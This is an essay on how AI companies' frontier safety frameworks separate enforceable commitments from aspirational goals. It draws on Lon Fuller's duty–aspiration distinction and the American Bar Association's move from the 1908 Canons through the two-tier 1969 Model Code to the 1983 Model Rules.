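# Separating enforceable minimums from aspirational goals in AI safety commitments

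## Duties, aspirations and what makes a promise binding

Frontier safety frameworks are published policies in which AI companies describe how they identify and manage severe risks from their most capable models, such as helping someone build biological weapons or attack critical computer systems. A typical framework names capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would be dangerous without extra protection, and describes the tests, security measures and release limits that go with them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first such policy appeared that September. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published frameworks by that December.

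Frameworks are one kind of voluntary AI commitment, a public promise about safety that no law requires a company to make. Other examples include the pledges that AI developers gave the White House in July 2023. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), frameworks are the most detailed form of voluntary risk management now in use, but they vary substantially in scope and enforceability. Part of that variation is in their wording. Some sentences state what a company must do, others state what it hopes to do, and a reader cannot always tell which is which. Should a company separate the two kinds of statement, and how would doing so affect enforcement, the company's credibility, and the effort it makes beyond the minimum?

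Consider two sentences of the kind that frameworks contain, both invented here for illustration:

> Before we release a new frontier model, we will test whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon, and we will publish the results on the day of release.

> We aim to lead the industry in preventing the misuse of AI for biological weapons.

On the day of release, a reader can check whether the company has published the test results. If it hasn't, it has broken its promise, however hard its staff worked and however good their reasons were. The sentence about leading the industry is much harder to check, because a company that came last could still have been aiming to lead. Critics can ask how much the company spent on the goal or doubt that it meant what it wrote, but they will never be able to show a breach.

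An enforceable minimum, or floor, is a stated level of conduct for which someone can establish a breach and a breach has consequences. The testing sentence is a candidate because its wording alone lets someone establish a breach. Whether a breach has consequences depends on facts outside the sentence, such as who is watching and what they can do. The sentence about leading the industry is an aspirational goal, a stated aim that its author intends to work towards, with no penalty for falling short.

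Real frameworks are rarely this tidy. Amazon's, as METR quotes it, commits the development team to "apply appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a critical threshold. This reads like an enforceable minimum, but Amazon decides what counts as appropriate. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. They complain, among other things, that vague commitments make it hard to determine whether a company has kept them.

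### Fuller's two moralities

Lon Fuller's *The Morality of Law* (1964) draws a well-known earlier version of this distinction in legal philosophy, between a morality of duty and a morality of aspiration. The morality of duty starts from the basic rules that an ordered society requires, usually phrased as "thou shalt not". The morality of aspiration starts from excellence and the fullest realization of human powers, and its classic statements are in Plato and Aristotle. A person who breaks a duty has done wrong, while a person who misses excellence has only fallen short. Fuller borrows a comparison from Adam Smith, who likened the rules of justice to the rules of grammar and the other virtues to the rules that critics lay down for fine writing. An editor can point to a grammatical mistake but not to the exact place where a novel fails to be sublime.

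Fuller uses high-stakes gambling as an example. A moralist of duty asks whether it does so much harm that everyone ought to refrain from it. If it does, the moralist could use much the same reasoning to draft a law against it, including for new problems, such as how to separate ruinous gambling from a friendly card game. A moralist of aspiration asks whether gambling is worthy of a human being. Perhaps it isn't, but that judgment amounts to disdain, and in Fuller's view it has no direct bearing on what the law should prohibit.

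Law can enforce only duties, partly because compulsion does not produce excellence. The law can remove some of the more serious obstacles to a good life and create conditions in which people can improve themselves, but it cannot make them do it. The other reason, which matters more for AI commitments, is that we want due process and public accountability before we punish someone, and these require definite standards. A careful observer can recognize defective performance near the bottom of the scale with what Fuller calls "comparative certainty", and can set formal standards for judging it. But the closer people come to the highest achievements, the less competent others are to appraise them. That is why committees award literary prizes and honorary degrees informally, often behind closed doors, and why few people object.

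Fuller argues that we often recognize what is bad without knowing what is perfectly good. He is answering an old objection, which he traces to Plato, that we must know the perfect good first. If that were true, every duty would rest on some ideal, and there would be little point in separating the two. But someone whose workmate asks for a hammer knows not to hand over a length of rope, even with no idea what the job is or what the perfect tool for it would be. Similarly, people who agree that killing is wrong may agree on very little about the good life.

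I think this reply carries over to AI, with a qualification.

Asking AI companies to publish their test results doesn't require agreement on what a perfectly safe company would look like. But the minimum standard is not always easy to identify either. Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, with thresholds often resting on words like "severe" or "acceptable". Fuller's comparative certainty therefore applies to a duty to publish results, but not yet to a duty to keep risk acceptable.

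Fuller imagines a moral scale with a pointer marking where duty stops and aspiration begins, and he describes much of moral argument as a fight over where the pointer belongs. If it is set too high, imposed obligation may stifle experiment and spontaneity. But when aspiration extends into the area of duty, people start to weigh and qualify their obligations by their own standards. His example is a poet who throws his wife into the river because he will write better poetry without her. Duties are useful because they resist this kind of weighing. They allow exceptions in proper cases, but other people can count on them in a way that they cannot count on an ideal. In AI frameworks, the company that has to obey the rule also decides where the pointer goes, a complication that Fuller's hypothetical legislator does not face.

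Fuller also ties duty to reciprocity, but he rejects a version of the Golden Rule in which I will treat you well only once you have assured me that you will do the same. He thinks this would turn morality into hostile trade. He does accept that my duty lapses once it is perfectly clear that you have no intention of returning the favor. An AI company that waits for its rivals' assurances before taking any precaution is following the version Fuller rejects. If it takes the precaution but reserves the right to stop if rivals plainly refuse to follow, its commitment is closer to an ordinary duty with a fail-safe.

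Fuller's distinction has shaped one set of professional rules. *Lon L. Fuller and the 1969 ABA Code of Professional Responsibility* (Ariens, 2023) traces the two tiers of the American Bar Association's 1969 code for lawyers to this distinction. *In the Shadow of the Shrine* (Niehoff, 2008) attributes the confusion in the bar's earlier canons to mixing duty with aspiration.

### Four ways for a statement to bind

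People may mean quite different things when they call a commitment "binding". The most familiar meaning is that breaking it carries a legal penalty. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but add that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A fine would be easy to apply to the invented testing sentence, but a court or regulator enforcing "appropriate safeguards" would first have to decide what was appropriate.

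A statement can also bind through internal governance. A board can overrule managers, a designated officer can refuse to sign off on a release, and employees can report a breach. In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied, OpenAI's board could reverse a decision by the company's leadership, and Anthropic promised to let staff report noncompliance anonymously to the officer in charge of its policy. These arrangements can work without any outsider knowing that something went wrong, but the person who enforces a rule may also be the one who wants to break it. Executives typically had final authority, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for the involvement of internal audit, the staff who check whether a company follows its own procedures.

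A company that publicly breaks its word may also damage its reputation and lose customers, recruits or the goodwill of regulators. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their dealings with regulators. But a breach can damage a company's reputation only if outsiders find out about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that external assessments of compliance with frameworks remain limited, partly because little information is public and there are no standardized external audits.

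Last, a commitment may be only a statement of intent, which its author can revise at will. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes voluntary commitments by AI laboratories in roughly these terms: the labs design the commitments, define the risks, choose the criteria and revise the text unilaterally, and they don't have to justify their safety decisions in any forum. This is a fair description of a bare pledge, but it fits less well where a law like California's obliges a company to follow what it has published. Nobody should rely on a bare pledge as they would on a contract, but employees and outsiders can still use it to see what the company currently plans and to compare it with the next version.

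One sentence can bind a company in several of these ways at once. Suppose a company puts the testing sentence in a framework covered by the California law, assigns an officer to check that the results are ready, and advertises the promise to customers. A missed publication could then lead to a fine, an internal investigation and bad press, though the company might still be free to delete the sentence before its next release. Another company could put the same sentence in a blog post, with no officer or legal duty behind it, and risk little except its reputation.

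Besides whether a commitment is binding, one has to ask who can act on a breach, how they would learn of it, and whether the author can change the text first.

### What the verbs signal

Readers usually look first at the verb to tell a duty from an aspiration. In legislation, the conventions are fairly settled. Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, finds that the Act expresses obligations with "shall", prohibitions with "shall not", and permissions with "may" or "is empowered to". But Lawniczak also finds many vague expressions, such as "to the extent to which", that make a statement true to a degree instead of simply true or false, so a requirement that uses "shall" can still be very soft.

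Engineers have gone further than lawyers in fixing what such words mean. In March 1997 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, issued *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), a short document known as RFC 2119. It defines a handful of capitalized words, and later standards can adopt the definitions by including one sentence. MUST and SHALL mark an absolute requirement, while MAY marks something truly optional. SHOULD is stronger than a wish, because although there may be valid reasons to ignore an item in particular circumstances, the reader has to understand and carefully weigh the full implications before doing so.

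Bradner also tells authors to use the imperatives sparingly, only where systems need them to work together or where they limit behavior that could cause harm. He warns that the force of the words depends on the requirement level of the document they appear in. A MUST in an optional standard binds only those who choose to follow it.

AI companies have no shared glossary of this kind, so their verbs are harder to interpret. "Must" and "shall" normally signal a minimum requirement. "Aim" signals a goal, since a company can aim for something and not achieve it. "Should" could express either a duty or advice unless the author defines it. In a statute, "may" grants a power or permission that someone might otherwise lack. But a company that writes "we may notify law enforcement" was already free to do that, so the sentence doesn't commit it to anything.

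This is why a change of verb can matter more than a change of topic. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of the framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In February 2025, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases; by August, it wrote only that it "may notify" them. Similarly, Google DeepMind first wrote that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, "will be updated", and later that it "may be updated if deemed necessary". Stelling and colleagues lowered both companies' scores, though they caution that a weaker public text doesn't necessarily mean weaker practice inside the company.

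"Will" causes the most trouble, because English uses it for both promises and predictions. In the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, "Signatories will" introduces the measures that companies commit to carrying out when they sign. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) uses the same verb for a goal. In February 2026, the company wrote "We will establish" an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards. The method was to match or exceed the combined efforts of the outsiders whom Anthropic rewards for finding them. Anthropic listed this as a goal with a target date of January 1, 2027, and stated only "moderate confidence" that it could achieve it, though the verb alone would suggest a binding minimum. It reported completing the work in October, ahead of the target date.

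## The American bar's 1969 code and its two tiers

American lawyers spent six decades under a code that mixed duties with ideals, and for much of that time states used it to punish them. The American Bar Association (ABA), then a thirty-year-old and fairly small voluntary national association of lawyers, approved its Canons of Professional Ethics on August 27, 1908. Ariens (2023), in *Honor, Conscience, and Rules*, suggests that elite lawyers were having an identity crisis. President Theodore Roosevelt had criticized them in a 1905 speech for serving the wealthy at the public's expense, and the ABA responded by forming a committee to consider a code of ethics. In its 1906 report, the committee twice called lawyers high priests "at the shrine of justice" and recommended that the ABA write a code.

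Niehoff reads the Canons as principles that members of a select club held themselves to, and that set them apart from other lawyers. The Canons were not meant as a national minimum standard, since a standard that every lawyer met would not have set the members apart.

### The 1908 Canons as a disciplinary code

The Canons numbered thirty-two at first and forty-seven by 1937. Some read as commands, such as Canon 1, which made it "the duty of the lawyer to maintain towards the Courts a respectful attitude". Others set goals, such as Canon 29, which told lawyers to "strive at all times to uphold the honor" of the profession. Canon 8 combined the two in one sentence. It said a lawyer "should endeavor to obtain full knowledge" of a client's cause before advising on it, and "is bound to give a candid opinion" of its merits. The second clause imposed a duty that a dishonest opinion would breach,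 but a lawyer who advised without full knowledge could still say he had tried to obtain it.

Even on client money, the language was advisory. Under Canon 11, which covered the subject in 39 words, lawyers "should" report such money promptly and "should not" mix it with their own without the client's knowledge and consent. The Pennsylvania Disciplinary Board's *Evolving Guidance Professional Standards Over the Years* contrasts those 39 words with the 2,871 in the current rule on safekeeping property.

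The preamble added that listing particular duties did not rule out others "equally imperative, though not specifically mentioned". This is sensible in a statement of ideals, since no list can exhaust good conduct, but alarming in a disciplinary code, because a lawyer could obey every Canon and still breach an unlisted duty.

Justice David Brewer of the United States Supreme Court served on the committee that drafted the Canons. According to Bowman (1982), in *The Proposed Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, he suggested drafting rules that legislatures or state high courts could make binding. The committee rejected his suggestion and wrote an oath for new lawyers instead. Bowman calls the result a "toothless tiger" that depended on the states for any enforcement.

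Most state bar associations had adopted the Canons by the mid-1920s, as Ariens recounts in *Lawyers, Professionalism, and Rules of Ethics*. The ABA grew enormously in membership and influence, and it issued hundreds of opinions on what the Canons meant. In Pennsylvania, the Canons were the basis for disciplinary action for nearly sixty years. The ABA added new Canons over time, but it never rewrote the original text for use in discipline.

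For example, no Canon specifically made it an offense for a lawyer to take a case and then ignore it, and *Neglect of a Legal Matter Entrusted to an Attorney* describes how courts in different states disagreed about whether they could punish it anyway. In 1956, an Arizona court held that a lawyer who had left an estate unsettled for twenty-two years had violated Canon 21, which told lawyers to be punctual in attendance and concise in the trial of cases. This stretched the Canon considerably, though the result was hardly unfair. But in 1930, a Florida court had reversed the disbarment of a lawyer who failed to pursue his client's claims, because disbarment required proof of bad faith or fraud.

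Critics faulted the Canons both as practical rules and as ideals. Law professor Anthony Amsterdam thought a lawyer in court would find them about as useful as a surgeon would find a Valentine's card in the middle of a heart operation, and *The Valentine's Card in the Operating Room* takes its title from his remark. A 1955 American Bar Foundation study found their form and content unsuited to disciplinary proceedings. But an earlier critic, whom Ariens quotes, complained that they dwelt on what a lawyer may not do and offered no worthy ideals. In 1966 John Sutton, a law professor at the University of Texas, explained how both complaints could be right. He wrote that people treated the Canons either as ethical goals or as minimum standards, when they were "an accidental combination of the two".

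### Sutton's design

In 1964, at the request of its president, Lewis Powell, the ABA set up a committee to evaluate the Canons. The committee decided that amendments would not be enough and began drafting a new document. Sutton, the committee's reporter, was responsible for the drafting. He had already led an effort to amend the Texas code of ethics. He admired Lon Fuller, and according to Ariens he adapted Fuller's moralities of duty and aspiration into two separate sets of provisions.

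Fuller took no part in the committee's work, but Sutton also relied on a statement on professional responsibility, written largely by Fuller and published in 1958 for a joint conference of the ABA and the Association of American Law Schools. In it, Fuller urged lawyers to consider the reasons for the profession's ethical restraints as well as the restraints themselves. The new code cited this statement more than twenty times, more than any other source.

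Sutton (1979) argues in *How Vulnerable is the Code of Professional Responsibility* that lawyers need more than a good set of disciplinary rules. Texas regulated more than sixty-five occupations at the time, and if law were just another of these, like cutting hair or boxing, rules with penalties would be enough. But lawyers think that being a professional means something more. Some want to achieve far more than the rules require, and for that they need to know the reasons behind the rules and what the profession could accomplish at its best.

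Sutton also uses fees to explain why the enforceable minimum has to be lower than good practice. One of the code's aspirational provisions told lawyers not to charge more than a reasonable fee, while the matching disciplinary rule prohibited only a "clearly excessive" one. Lawyers are likely to disagree about what is reasonable in a given case, and Sutton thinks it would be unduly harsh to discipline a lawyer for a fee that was set in good faith but looked too high by the time of the hearing. But telling lawyers only to avoid clearly excessive fees would be poor advice on what to charge.

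If the drafters had written a single standard at the level of good practice, disciplinary authorities would have enforced it harshly and unevenly. If they had written it at the level of punishable misconduct, lawyers might have taken it as a guide to honorable practice, and ordinary conduct could have gotten worse. By writing two standards, they hoped to give lawyers fair notice of the conduct for which they could lose their licenses, while still stating the profession's ideals. Sutton was explaining his own work a decade later, so his account may be tidier than the committee's thinking was at the time, but he also called for a substantial revision in the same article.

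### The three parts of the Model Code

The Model Code of Professional Responsibility had nine chapters. Each chapter had a Canon as its heading, followed by numbered Ethical Considerations (ECs) and then Disciplinary Rules (DRs). A Preliminary Statement explained what each part was for.

The Canons were now "axiomatic norms" that expressed in general terms the conduct expected of lawyers. They had lost most of their old function and worked as a table of contents. In the Nebraska Supreme Court's *Code of Professional Responsibility* (1990), one state's version of the text, Canon 4 introduces the chapter on clients' confidences, for example, and Canon 7 introduces the one on zealous representation.

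The Ethical Considerations were "aspirational in character" and set objectives for every lawyer to strive towards. The Disciplinary Rules were "mandatory in character" and stated the "minimum level of conduct below which no lawyer can fall" without facing discipline. The Ethical Considerations generally used "should", while the Disciplinary Rules generally used "shall" or "shall not". Sutton describes the Disciplinary Rules as penal and says the drafters meant them solely for regulating lawyers.

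The Preliminary Statement left one link between the tiers, allowing an agency applying a Disciplinary Rule to "find interpretive guidance" in the Ethical Considerations. This was understandable, because the rules were short and used words such as "adequate" without defining them, so tribunals had to look somewhere for their meaning. But it meant that an ideal could help decide a disciplinary case, even though nobody could be charged with falling short of it. Lawyers therefore had to read both tiers to know exactly what the minimum was.

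The Model Code changed the structure of the rules more than their substance. Bowman counts only four changes in the law of legal ethics between the old Canons and the Model Code. One allowed lawyers to use titles derived from their law degrees, such as "Doctor". A more important one made neglect of a client's case a disciplinary matter.

The ABA's House of Delegates, its policymaking body, adopted the Model Code without amendment on August 12, 1969. Sutton calls the process "essentially a political one". The committee had published two earlier drafts and gave considerable weight to lawyers' reactions, since the code needed the delegates' votes. Sutton attributes the code's easy passage largely to its conservatism, particularly about advertising and new ways of selling legal services, which many influential lawyers loathed. Lawyers thus had much influence over the rules that would bind them.

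The vote did not itself expose any lawyer to punishment, because the ABA leaves discipline to the state supreme courts and the agencies they designate, as the ABA Journal's *Work in Progress* explains. The Model Code gained legal force when states adopted it. Ariens reports that forty-three states and the District of Columbia did so in less than three years, usually with few changes. Four more state bar associations applied it to their own members. States had also adopted the 1908 Canons, but this time the drafters had written part of the text for use in disciplinary proceedings.

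### One neglectful lawyer, three tiers

The chapter on competence shows how the code's parts fitted together. The drafters had reason to care about competence. In 1967–68, the grievance committee of New York City's bar association recorded 828 offenses against clients, 452 of which involved neglect. The table below sets the chapter's heading beside one of its Ethical Considerations, EC 6-4, and DR 6-101, the Disciplinary Rule on failing to act competently.

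| Provision | What it tells a lawyer | If the lawyer falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Canon 6 | "A lawyer should represent a client competently" | Nothing follows directly, because the Canon is a general norm and a chapter heading |
| EC 6-4 | He "should use proper care to safeguard the interests of his client", prepare adequately and give his legal work "appropriate attention" | No penalty, because the provision is aspirational |
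| DR 6-101(A) | He shall not handle a matter that he knows or should know he is not competent to handle, handle one "without preparation adequate in the circumstances", or "neglect a legal matter entrusted to him" | The state can discipline him |

Imagine that a woman hires a lawyer, Hale, to sue the driver who injured her. Hale takes a fee, then does nothing for two years and ignores her calls. The legal deadline for suing passes, and she loses her claim.

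Hale has obviously not represented his client competently, as he should under Canon 6. But the canon gives no detail beyond "competently", and a disciplinary board would need something more definite to charge him with. EC 6-4 describes his failure more exactly, because he didn't use proper care and gave the case no attention. A board could consult EC 6-4 to understand what a client should be able to expect, but could not punish Hale for falling short of it, because it is only an aspiration. The board can punish him under DR 6-101(A)(3), because he neglected a matter that his client entrusted to him, which the rule already prohibited. The penalty could be anything from a reprimand to the loss of his license.

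The Illinois Supreme Court decided a similar case, *In re Taylor*, in 1977. Taylor had taken $75 for a divorce he never started. He had also taken $150 to defend a woman in a wrongful death action but filed no answer, so the court entered a default judgment against her. He argued that only moral turpitude, not neglect, could justify discipline. That argument had more or less worked in Florida in 1930, but the Illinois court rejected it and suspended him for a year.

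If Hale instead investigates the accident and prepares the case well, but writes the wrong date in his calendar and files the suit a day late, his client is no better off than before. She may be able to sue him for malpractice, and he has fallen short of the "proper care" in EC 6-4. Has he also neglected her case?

The ABA's ethics committee defined neglect in its Informal Opinion 1273, issued in 1973, as involving indifference and a consistent failure to carry out one's obligations to a client, or a conscious disregard for them. Neglect usually took more than a single act or omission, and an inadvertent mistake did not count. This definition would seem to clear Hale, but the committee declined to answer a question about a lawyer in almost exactly his situation, who had prepared a claim adequately and then missed the deadline, because further facts might change the result. It also declined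 to answer a question about a lawyer who had done little or nothing on a case for a year.

*Neglect of a Legal Matter* objects that the committee read conditions into the rule that were not in its text. On this view, a single lapse is still neglect even if the lawyer acted in good faith, which should affect only the severity of the punishment. That is the more natural reading of the words. But Sutton preferred to reserve discipline for intentional, gross and habitual neglect, because tribunals judge care with hindsight and would enforce a stricter rule "selectively and raggedly". Texas's version of DR 6-101 settled part of the question in its text by prohibiting a lawyer only from "willfully or intentionally" neglecting a matter. A late filing could therefore be a disciplinary offense under the plain words of the ABA's rule but not under Texas's.

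Finally, suppose Hale files on time and does excellent work, but only because he fears a malpractice suit. He has complied with the Disciplinary Rule and done everything in EC 6-4, but he falls short of EC 6-5, under which lawyers should take pride in their work and have a "higher motivation" than fear of liability or discipline. A disciplinary board would struggle to prove why a lawyer had done his job well, but it did not have to, because the drafters made this provision an aspiration.

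## Why the bar dropped the two-tier code in 1983

In the summer of 1977, eight years after the ABA adopted the Model Code, its president appointed a commission to decide whether the code still gave lawyers adequate guidance. Robert Kutak, a securities lawyer from Omaha, chaired it. Geoffrey Hazard, a law professor, guided the drafting as its reporter but had no vote. According to *The Kutak Commission*, a history by Kutak Rock, the law firm that carries Kutak's name, the members first expected to amend the existing text. They ended up replacing it with one that had no separate tier of Ethical Considerations.

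### How the wording blurred the tiers

The Model Code's Preliminary Statement clearly distinguished aspirational provisions from mandatory ones, but many provisions weren't worded accordingly. Niehoff's example of an ideal in mandatory language is EC 1-1, the first Ethical Consideration, under which improving the bar's competence "to meet the highest standards is the ethical responsibility of every lawyer". A lawyer would read "responsibility" as a duty, yet nobody could tell him what he had to do to fulfill it. Bowman points to EC 5-15, which contains the words "A lawyer should never", though an aspirational provision should leave more room for falling short than "never" does.

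EC 2-23, on fees, combined an aim with a specific prohibition. Lawyers were to be zealous in avoiding fee disputes, and they were not to sue a client for a fee except to prevent fraud or gross imposition. Anyone with access to the court records could check whether a lawyer had sued.

Some Ethical Considerations repeated a rule. EC 5-14 and EC 5-15 restated DR 5-105(A), on conflicts of interest between clients, and Bowman argues that this made them as mandatory as the rule. The penalty still came from the rule, but a lawyer who found the same duty in both tiers would learn that some Ethical Considerations were compulsory without being able to tell from the text which ones.

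The Disciplinary Rules had the opposite problem, because some didn't read like rules. Niehoff cites DR 5-105(C), which lists conditions under which a lawyer "may" take on a client despite a conflict. This is a weak example, because the permission is an exception to a prohibition, and a lawyer who takes on the client without meeting the conditions is still in breach.

The heading of Disciplinary Rule 9-101 told lawyers to avoid "even the appearance of impropriety", and whether something looks improper depends on who is looking. The text under the heading clearly banned former government lawyers from working on matters they had handled in office. The drafters could have kept the ban and dropped the heading, or moved the heading to the aspirational tier.

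States added to the confusion when they adopted the code. Texas and Virginia left out the statement that distinguished the two tiers, and several other states, apparently including Iowa, did the same. Illinois, Kansas, Massachusetts, New Mexico and Oklahoma adopted the Disciplinary Rules without the Ethical Considerations, but the Massachusetts court announced that it would still interpret the rules in light of the considerations. A lawyer who moved between states could therefore find that a sentence that had been an ideal was now a duty, or was no longer in the code.

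### The lawyer who wrote himself into a will

John Behnke practiced law in Parkersburg, Iowa. In 1962 he took over his late father's practice and soon met two of his father's clients, Eilert and Nellie Wumkes, an elderly and very wealthy brother and sister who had never married.

In January 1975, Behnke drafted wills for the Wumkeses in which each left everything to the other. If the other had already died, the property would go to several people, including Behnke, who stood to receive land worth about $320,000. Within two weeks, the Wumkeses had another lawyer revoke these wills. That June, after Eilert had apparently suffered a stroke, Behnke brought an identical will to Eilert's nursing home. The staff refused to witness it, so Behnke signed as a witness himself, knowing he would forfeit his share. He testified that Eilert, who was eighty-seven, knew what he was signing. In *Committee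 on Prof. Ethics, Etc. v. Behnke*, Chief Justice Reynoldson (1979) found the evidence overwhelmingly against Behnke.

EC 5-5 covered this situation. It said that, unless the circumstances were exceptional, a lawyer who would benefit from a client's document "should insist" that another lawyer, chosen by the client, prepare it. Behnke argued that a state could not discipline him for violating an Ethical Consideration. The Supreme Court of Iowa replied by quoting its own 1976 decision, which said of the Ethical Considerations that lawyers "are not free to view them merely as aspirational". The court conceded that it had never before disciplined a lawyer for violating an Ethical Consideration and nothing else. But it saw no reason to draw that distinction, and held that "violation of an ethical consideration, standing alone, will support disciplinary action". It found the other charges against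 Behnke unproved and suspended him for at least three years for violating EC 5-5 alone.

Behnke also argued that EC 5-5 was unconstitutionally vague. The court answered that no code could contain enough "thou shalt nots" to identify every temptation, and that lawyers could be assumed to know that some widely condemned conduct would lead to discipline. This reasoning is uncomfortably close to the preamble of the 1908 Canons, which referred to unlisted but "equally imperative" duties. EC 5-5 was clear enough to give Behnke fair notice of what the profession expected of him, but if he had read the ABA's description of the two tiers, he would not have known that he could lose his license for violating EC 5-5.

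Iowa had already fixed this part of its code by the time the court ruled. In December 1977, it moved the substance of the sentence about wills into a new Disciplinary Rule, under which a lawyer "shall not prepare" such a document unless he is a close relative of the client. The new rule did not apply to Behnke, because he had drafted the wills under the old wording.

Other courts disagreed about the tiers. In 1977, an Indiana appeals court held that only the Disciplinary Rules defined a violation of the code, and Bowman calls this the more common position. But the Supreme Court of Minnesota also punished a lawyer under EC 5-5, in *In Re Disciplinary Action Against Prueter* (1984). Prueter had drafted a will and a trust that left him and his wife half of a friend's roughly $325,000 estate, and the friend died eleven days later. A referee recommended a private reprimand and $5,000 worth of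 free legal work for the poor. The court made the reprimand public instead. Prueter did not contest the violation, so nobody argued about whether an aspirational provision could support discipline, and the court did not raise the question.

### The case for rules alone

Kutak thought decisions like Iowa's were to be expected. In a 1980 passage that Niehoff quotes, he wrote that the trouble with aspirational standards is that "too often they do not remain aspirational" but tend "to become enforceable rules".

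The Model Code's gaps help explain why. Its drafters had written mostly for lawyers who went to court, and Hazard liked to repeat a remark that the Code suited practice in downstate Illinois in the 1860s. By the 1970s, many lawyers spent their time advising corporations, negotiating contracts or dealing with government agencies, and often no Disciplinary Rule covered what they did. It was unclear, for example, whether a corporation's lawyer represented the company, its board or its officers. A court that found no rule for such a case would naturally look at the Ethical Considerations, and some courts went further and enforced the Canons.

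Kutak thought ideals had value. Writing in the ABA Journal in January 1980, he presented the new rules as the "next logical step" from the Model Code's own split between the tiers. They would state "the necessary, but not the entire, content of ethical lawyer behavior". L. Ray Patterson, a law school dean who became the commission's legal consultant, had been blunter in the same journal in 1977. He wanted the profession to renounce the "fiction" that lawyers' ethical problems were a matter of ethics and not of law. He saw the Model Code as a transitional document on the way to a real body of law for lawyers.

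Hazard wanted the new rules to be that body of law. Hodes (2019), in *Reflections on a Thirty-Five Year Collaboration*, describes him as a committed textualist who thought that if a rule's words made for bad policy, people should get them changed but honor them until then. On this view, Iowa's court should have applied the label on EC 5-5, if Iowa's version had one, and used the new Disciplinary Rule only against later lawyers.

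Separating rules from aspirations also had the less obvious purpose of making lawyers take the rules seriously. A long-standing rule required lawyers to tell the court about legal authority that went directly against their client. According to Hodes, Hazard never stopped being surprised when serious lawyers called it "radical" to suggest that this rule should be taken literally. In a document full of exhortations, lawyers can easily mistake an unwelcome duty for another exhortation.

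Hazard applied the same standard to the commission's own proposals. An early draft held lawyers who advised or negotiated to a stronger duty to third parties, based on unconscionability, or gross unfairness. *Professionalism as Bar Politics* (Schneyer, 1989), an archival history of the drafting, reports that the commission had dropped this proposal by 1981. Hazard explained in a letter to Kutak that "unconscionability" was too vague for a disciplinary rule. It might discourage proper conduct, and it gave lawyers too little notice of what could get them punished.

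### The defense of the old format

Many lawyers wanted to keep the two tiers. Kutak reported in December 1980 that the commission had found "substantial sentiment" for doing so. At a hearing in New York, the chairman of the ethics committee of one lawyers' association complained that the commission was throwing out language that had acquired a particular meaning.

The new format's opponents included the National Organization of Bar Counsel, which represents the lawyers who handle misconduct complaints for state bars. At its 1980 meeting in Honolulu, it surveyed representatives of thirteen states, and all thirteen were against the change. Their opposition is evidence against the claim that mixing ideals with rules had made discipline unworkable, since these lawyers should have been the first to say so if it had.

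This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Three of the thirteen came from California, Massachusetts and Oklahoma, whose codes had no Ethical Considerations. Two more came from Texas and Virginia, where the text didn't distinguish the tiers. So at least five of them were defending a structure that their own states had never properly adopted. Thirteen people at a meeting are also a small sample. Still, nobody from the remaining eight states wanted to get rid of the Ethical Considerations either, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the structure had failed everywhere.

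Bowman gives the organization's reasons. Nearly half of all practicing lawyers had graduated since 1970 and studied the Model Code in law school, while the rest had worked under it for ten years. Courts had built a body of decisions around its provisions. No one was calling for a new format, and many states might refuse to adopt one.

Kutak replied that lawyers had coped with wholesale revisions of probate, commercial and bankruptcy law and would cope with this one. He also thought that adding all the missing rules to the existing structure would make a complicated document worse. Bowman doubted that lawyers knew the Model Code at all, though his evidence was his own experience in one state. When he ran West Virginia's state bar, at least three lawyers a week phoned him to ask what the Code said, and he found it perfectly clear on at least three-quarters of their questions. Some told him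 they couldn't find anything in it.

The bar counsel may also have liked some of the vagueness. In 1982, their organization asked the commission to restore several broad prohibitions from the Model Code, including one on conduct "prejudicial to the administration of justice". A prosecutor can apply a phrase like this to misconduct that nobody foresaw, but it is much less useful to a lawyer who wants to know in advance what is forbidden.

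A different objection was that the profession would lose something if it stopped stating its ideals. Schwartz (1980), in *The Death and Regeneration of Ethics*, observed that most of the public debate was about particular rules, such as when lawyers must reveal a client's secrets, while the commission was proposing to eliminate about half of the Model Code. Schwartz thought this elimination mattered more for the bar's standards and its idea of itself than for any particular dilemma.

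Niehoff quotes later critics who found "a certain lifelessness" in the finished rules. He is amused that Rule 3.4 has a grand title about fairness to the opposing party but lists misconduct that is close to criminal. Ariens (2023), in *What's the Point of an Ethics Code?*, writes that bar leaders were surprised, after 1983, to find lawyers looking "at nothing but the rules". This is an impression, though it may well be right. Testing it would require comparing how lawyers behaved before and after the change, and in states that did and did not make it.

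### Two formats and a vote

In May 1981, the commission gave the American Bar Association (ABA) a choice of two formats for its proposed final draft, according to the ABA's *Chair's Introduction*. The commission recommended black-letter rules (concise statements of what the law requires), each followed by a comment. Lawyers already knew this layout from the Restatements, a widely used series of summaries of American law. The alternative kept the Model Code's three-part structure. In February 1982, the House of Delegates chose rules with comments by a substantial majority.

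The comments had a narrower purpose than the Ethical Considerations. In the commission's 1980 draft, as Schneyer (1980) notes in *The Model Rules and Problems of Code Interpretation and Enforcement*, a comment "explains and illustrates the meaning and purpose of the Rule", and it did not set an objective beyond the rule. In theory, a tribunal could therefore use a comment to interpret a rule without applying a higher standard, but some aspirations remained in the comments and in the rules themselves.

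The House took another eighteen months to agree on the content. Its August 1982 meeting got no further than the rule on fees. Kutak died of a heart attack in January 1983. By the time the delegates met again that February, opponents had filed 216 amendments, and the House adopted many of them, particularly on confidentiality. It adopted the Model Rules on August 2, 1983, after four more hours of debate.

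### Explaining the decision

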